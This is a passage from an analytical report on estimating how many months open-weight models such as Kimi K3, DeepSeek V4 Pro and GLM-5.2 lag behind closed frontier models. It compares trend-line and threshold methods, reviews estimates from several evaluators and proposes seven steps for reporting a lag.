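scaling01 reported both kinds of estimate for Kimi K3. The first is an interval, which runs from the lag behind the closed record-setter just above Kimi K3 to the lag behind the one just below. The second is the distance between fitted lines for American and Chinese models.

| Index | Interval for Kimi K3 | Distance between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
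| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |

On both indices, the trend lines give a longer lag than the interval does, because Kimi K3 scored above the Chinese trend. scaling01 prefers the lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the lag is growing, but acknowledges that the result depends on the type of curve and that the lines can hide a break in the trend. Kimi K3 could have marked such a break or just been an unusually good model. Raschka's later figures, from a different index, suggest a real improvement, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was even closer to the closed frontier at its release than Kimi K3 had been.

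The Artificial Analysis index cannot go above 100, but a straight trend line would eventually predict scores higher than that. scaling01 instead fitted an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the limit.

The ECI figures use a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. By 1 September, Epoch AI had raised the score to 157.3. This revision doesn't change the interval, because Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its lag behind Epoch AI's closed line is about 5.1 months measured to its launch, or 5.5 months measured to the release of its weights. The September score still has a 90% range five points wide, or about four months of progress by closed models (own calculations, from the September scores).

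Relying on a single test can widen the range further. When UK AISI / CAISI placed Kimi K3 on a chart of cybersecurity capability in July, they had only its results on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. They drew the American trend line beside it but gave no lag in months, which seems right for such a loose measurement.

scaling01 also extended the Chinese line forward, to an estimated score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview. The line gets there on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The open-weight line from R1 used above reaches 161 about two weeks later, though it relies on many of the same scores. The range covers uncertainty in the fitted line, but not the chance that open-weight developers will speed up or slow down.

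### Turning a score gap into months

Analysts sometimes want to convert a score gap into a time lag. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind and reported an average gap of 8 ECI points. It compared that gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart, so a reader could easily mistake the lag for 8.5 months.

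There are three reasons for the difference, and each accounts for part of the 4.5 months:

| Way of getting a lag | Result |
|---|---|
| Time from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 months |
| 8 points at the trend rate of 14 points a year | 6.9 months |
| Epoch AI's lag, counting only a higher score as catching up | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's lag with its tie rule | 4 months |

The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was slower than the trend. GPT-5 held the record when it came out, but the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 did not, because OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day. Measuring from one record to the next would have given a faster rate.

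The drop from 6.9 to six months comes largely from frontiers moving in steps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and the first closed model to beat it was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.4. By 28 May 2026 the score gap had reached 7.7 points, but 1.8 of those already existed on the day Gemini 3 Pro came out. Closed models gained the other 5.9 points during the 6.3 months that count as lag (own calculation, from the May 2026 table). Dividing the whole gap by a rate of progress treats all 7.7 points as if they had built up over time.

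The tie rule removes the last two months, because it ignores part of the score gap.

In October 2025, a similar comparison came much closer to the reported lag. Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months and compared a gap of about 7 points to the step from o3 to GPT-5, which took 3.7 months. In May, 8 points corresponded to more than eight months because the two models being compared were much further apart in time. A rate fitted to many records is safer than one taken from a single pair, and it should come from the same period as the gap. At the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, 8 points would equal 16 months.

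### Choosing between lines and thresholds

A fitted line can be higher than the score of any model in its group. On 1 July 2025 the open-weight line stood at 143.1, but the best open-weight model, the updated R1, scored 142.0. The first closed model to reach 142.0 was o1, 6.4 months earlier. The lines put the lag at 4.6 months on that date, nearly two months shorter than the lag users of open-weight models experienced. The closed line can also be too high. On 27 August 2026, extended past the last record, it had reached 165.0, while Fable 5 still held the record with 162.5 (own calculations, from the September scores).

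Some of this credit is built into the method. The line runs through the records at the moment of their release, and between releases the real frontier stays flat while the line keeps rising. On average, the line reaches a score about half a release interval before any model does. Closed records came about 53 days apart, so their line is early by nearly a month. If both sides have lines and set records about equally often, the two errors mostly cancel. They do not cancel when an analyst compares one open-weight model with the closed line:

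| Open-weight model | ECI | Lag behind the closed line | First closed model to reach the score | Lag behind that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 9.2 months | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 8.6 months | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.5 months | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7 months |

We calculated all the lags from the scores as of 1 September 2026, counting to the day each model's weights were released. The trend line gives the longer lag in every case, by about a month on average. The difference is largest for GLM-5.2 because closed models made little progress between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the line smooths over that pause.

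A new model can also change the estimated lag of an older one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about six points above the line Epoch AI had fitted in September and near the top of its 90% prediction range. This may be the start of another break in the trend or a single good result. Adding Fable 5.2 to the fit makes the closed-model line steeper and lengthens Kimi K3's lag from 5.5 months to about 6.2, even though Fable 5.2 came out more than three months after Kimi K3's weights (own calculation, which leaves out GPT-6 Astra and ignores a small change in Epoch AI's scoring method). The threshold lag stays at 4.7 months because Fable 5.2 doesn't affect when closed models first reached 157.

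The threshold method is better for questions about what people could use and when. A defender or a buyer needs the dates when real models became available, and those dates do not change when an analyst refits a trend line. The method is also safer soon after a possible break in the trend, when there are too few new records to fit a new line.

Trend lines are more useful than threshold dates for comparing rates of progress, or for describing a period in which a few early or late releases would distort the lag. They are also less affected by gaps in testing, since one missing model usually shifts a line less than it shifts the date when a threshold is reached. Forecasters have to assume some rate of progress anyway, and a line at least makes that assumption visible.

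## Why estimates for the same model disagree, and how to report a lag

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. By the end of July, four sources had published estimates of its lag behind the best closed models, ranging from 2.2 to 8 months. One of the sources was DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The closed models' release dates below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table.

| Lag | Source | Tests | Closed models used for comparison | Cost condition | Conversion rule |
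|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 months | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | none stated | first closed model with an equal or higher score |
| 3 to 6 months | *DeepSeek-V4* | reasoning tests chosen by DeepSeek | ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | maximum effort | none stated |
| 5 months | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | five attempts of 2.5 million tokens | closed model with comparable results |
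| 8 months | CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five subjects | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | token limits on long tasks | distance between trend lines |

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's figure comes from one sentence in its summary of reasoning results. V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded from this that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months".

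DeepSeek did not explain how it converted the scores into months. The two models that V4 Pro beat were 4.4 and 5.2 months old, and the two that beat it were 1.6 and 2.1 months old. Those ages suggest a lag of roughly two to five months (own calculation, from the May 2026 table). DeepSeek's own range is about a month longer at each end, even though the company has an interest in a short lag.

The sentence covers only reasoning. On agentic tasks, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an internal evaluation and came close to Opus 4.5. That implies a lag of five to seven months (own calculation), which is consistent with AISI's finding that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks.

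Other readers got different lags from the same report. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's scores put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, instead compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which were roughly half a year old, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CFR also applied the 3-to-6-month figure to the whole model. A reader can therefore get a lag of anywhere from two to six months from the same report, depending on which comparison they use.

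### Estimates for GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and its weights on 16 June 2026. The estimates for this model are closer together:

| Lag | Source | Tests | Closed model | Cost condition | Conversion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | none stated | first closed model with an equal or higher score |
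| 4 months | AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | five attempts of 2.5 million tokens | comparable results |
| 4 months | CAISI | four cybersecurity benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | token or message limits | similar level on a fitted scale |
| about 6 months | CAISI | 15 benchmarks in four subjects | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | token limits on long tasks | similar level on a fitted scale |
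| 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues | four tests of long office and programming tasks | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | none stated | first open-weight model to pass a chosen closed model |
| just under 7 months | AISI | simulated 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 100 million tokens per run | similar average progress |

AISI's overall range of four to seven months comes from its two rows. The two institutes used different tests, so their agreement on Opus 4.6 is good evidence for a four-month lag in cybersecurity, at least on shorter tasks.

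Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implies a much shorter lag because Opus 4.7 was only two months old at the time. This is also the only comparison for either model that requires similar token use on both sides.

### How much each choice explains

Release dates explain almost none of the disagreement. Both developers posted the weights on launch day, and all the closed models in the two tables were publicly available. Restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview do not affect these matches because they came out later than the closed models used for comparison.

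None of the estimates in the tables is a cost-matched lag, so a dollar limit cannot explain why they disagree. Token limits could matter, but AISI's matches stayed the same when it allowed 20 times as many tokens per attempt.

The conversion rule had little effect on CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, since counting from GPT-5 gives nearly the same lag as the trend lines do.

Most of the difference comes from the testing. The tracker, AISI and CAISI each matched V4 Pro with a closed model, and counting from those models gives lags of 66, 151 and 260 days, respectively. The matching rules are similar, but the lags differ by up to 6.4 months (own calculations, from the May 2026 table).

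GLM-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison because each institute changed the tests but kept the model and the matching rule the same. CAISI's estimate of the lag was 1.8 months longer across all subjects than in cybersecurity. AISI's estimate was 2.4 months longer on the network attack than on short tasks (own calculations).

DeepSeek's and CAISI's score tables show how the choice of tests can have such a large effect. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests for which DeepSeek listed both scores, and on 4 of CAISI's 9. It won at a similar rate in both tables but lost by wider margins in CAISI's. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but by just under 10 points at most on DeepSeek's percentage-scored tests (own counts). The CTF-Archive result is less certain than the other two because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

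The tester's setup matters too. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek put V4 Pro 0.2 points behind Opus 4.6, while CAISI put it five points behind. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro in its own software, with up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. CAISI used different software and stopped each run at 500,000 weighted tokens, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a fraction. Chance may explain some of the five-point gap. On GPQA Diamond, which has short answers, both testers put V4 Pro about one point behind.

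Even the same evaluator can report different scores for a model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its 8 July assessment and at 24% in a joint assessment with UK AISI released on 23 July.

No one can tell from the published data how much of the 6.4 months is due to the choice of tests, their weights or the testers' settings, because all three differ between the Artificial Analysis index and CAISI's suite. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, but its May table gives scores for only four, and GPT-5 is not one of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether GPT-5 would still be the closest match with different weights.

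CAISI's own tests probably don't fully explain its long lag estimate. On the ECI scores of 1 September 2026, GPT-5 was also the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's level.

### Whether the lag is growing

The same choices can reverse the trend. GLM-5.2 came out 53 days after V4 Pro, so the lag fell only if its matching closed model was more than 53 days newer than V4 Pro's:

| Source | V4 Pro matched with | GLM-5.2 matched with | Closed match newer by | Change in lag |
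|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 16 days | 37 days longer |
| AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 days | 20 days shorter |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | 126 days | 73 days shorter |

These are our own calculations from the May 2026 release dates. All three sources rated GLM-5.2 above V4 Pro, but they disagree on whether open-weight models were catching up. The apparent improvement in CAISI's results may come from its change of tests. CAISI later assessed Kimi K3 and, in September, GLM-5.3 (the assessment Fasano and colleagues cite), but both assessments covered only cybersecurity, so they do not settle this disagreement.

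Estimates over longer periods also disagree:

| Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | December 2024 to June 2026 | fell from 9.8 months to 3.4 |
| AISI | open-weight models of January to September 2025, then spring and early summer 2026 | fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 |
| Dborin, average of 18 measures | to June 2026 | flat at just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025, then January to May 2026 | rose from 3 months to 4 |
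| *How far behind are open models?* | since January 2025 | rose to 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 on private ones |

The starting point strongly affects whether the lag appears to grow or shrink. The longest lag on the tracker is for DeepSeek V3, released on 26 December 2024, while the shortest in the 17-benchmark study is around the release of R1, 25 days later. A trend that starts with V3 on the tracker is likely to fall, and one that starts with R1 in the study is likely to rise. On the ECI, V3 was only 3.4 months behind. If that is right, V3's lag was no longer than GLM-5.2's on the tracker, and the lag did not fall between those two models.

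In the 17-benchmark study, repeating the analysis with only Chinese open-weight models gave basically the same results back to July 2024, so Meta's declining role in open-weight models does not explain the rise. The rise also appears separately on public and private tests, which makes it less likely that a few faulty benchmarks caused it.

AISI has the best-controlled evidence of a shrinking lag. It chose its 70 short tasks from a set of 96 to compare new models with old ones. But it has not published the 2025 results in detail, the two ranges overlap, and the finding applies only to hacking.

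Barry's lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is measured to October. Measured to the release of the weights, it is 4.1 months, close to GLM-5.2's 4.3 months on AISI's short tasks (own calculations), so Barry's estimate need not contradict AISI's.

Kimi K3 came close to closed models on one cyber test but remained far behind on another. In AISI's simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one of ten runs. GPT-5.5, the first public model known to have completed the attack, came out 95 days before Kimi K3's weights. Measured by first completion, the lag was 3.1 months (own calculation), though one success in ten could be luck. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models did so in 20 on average, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

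### How to report a lag

An estimate is easiest to compare with others if the analyst takes seven steps:

1. State the question. A buyer, a defender and a government agency may need different closed models and different dates.

2. Use the same kind of date on both sides, as far as possible.

3. Name the closed model and its release date. Readers can then turn "about six months" into 187 days, or substitute another model.

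4. List the tests, the index version and whoever ran them. For a fitted index, give the date of the fit as well.

5. State the cost limit and the tie rule, even if the limit is "none".

6. Give a range from at least two methods. A second set of tests is also worth including, because changing the conversion rule on the same scores may move the result much less than changing the tests.

7. Date the estimate, and state whether the count stops at the model's release or on a later day.

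Here are the seven steps for GLM-5.2, using the ECI as the main measure:

| Step | Entry for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Question | How long had the public been able to use a closed model of this general ability when GLM-5.2's weights came out? |
| Dates | closed model's public release; open-weight model's weights posted |
| Closed model | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| Tests | ECI, 41 benchmarks from several evaluators, scores as of 1 September 2026 |
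| Cost limit and tie rule | no limit; an equal or higher score counts as catching up |
| Range | 6.9 months by the threshold method, 8.6 behind the closed trend line; 3.4 by the threshold method on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1 |
| Date of estimate | at release, 16 June 2026 |

The lags are this report's own calculations, except for the tracker's 3.4 months. A headline could shorten them to "about seven months behind on the ECI, or three on the Artificial Analysis index". Averaging the two would give five months, which neither index supports.

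Even in this example, the lag depends on the date of measurement. GLM-5.2's lag on the ECI had grown to 250 days (8.2 months) by 26 July, the day before Moonshot posted the weights of the higher-scoring Kimi K3.
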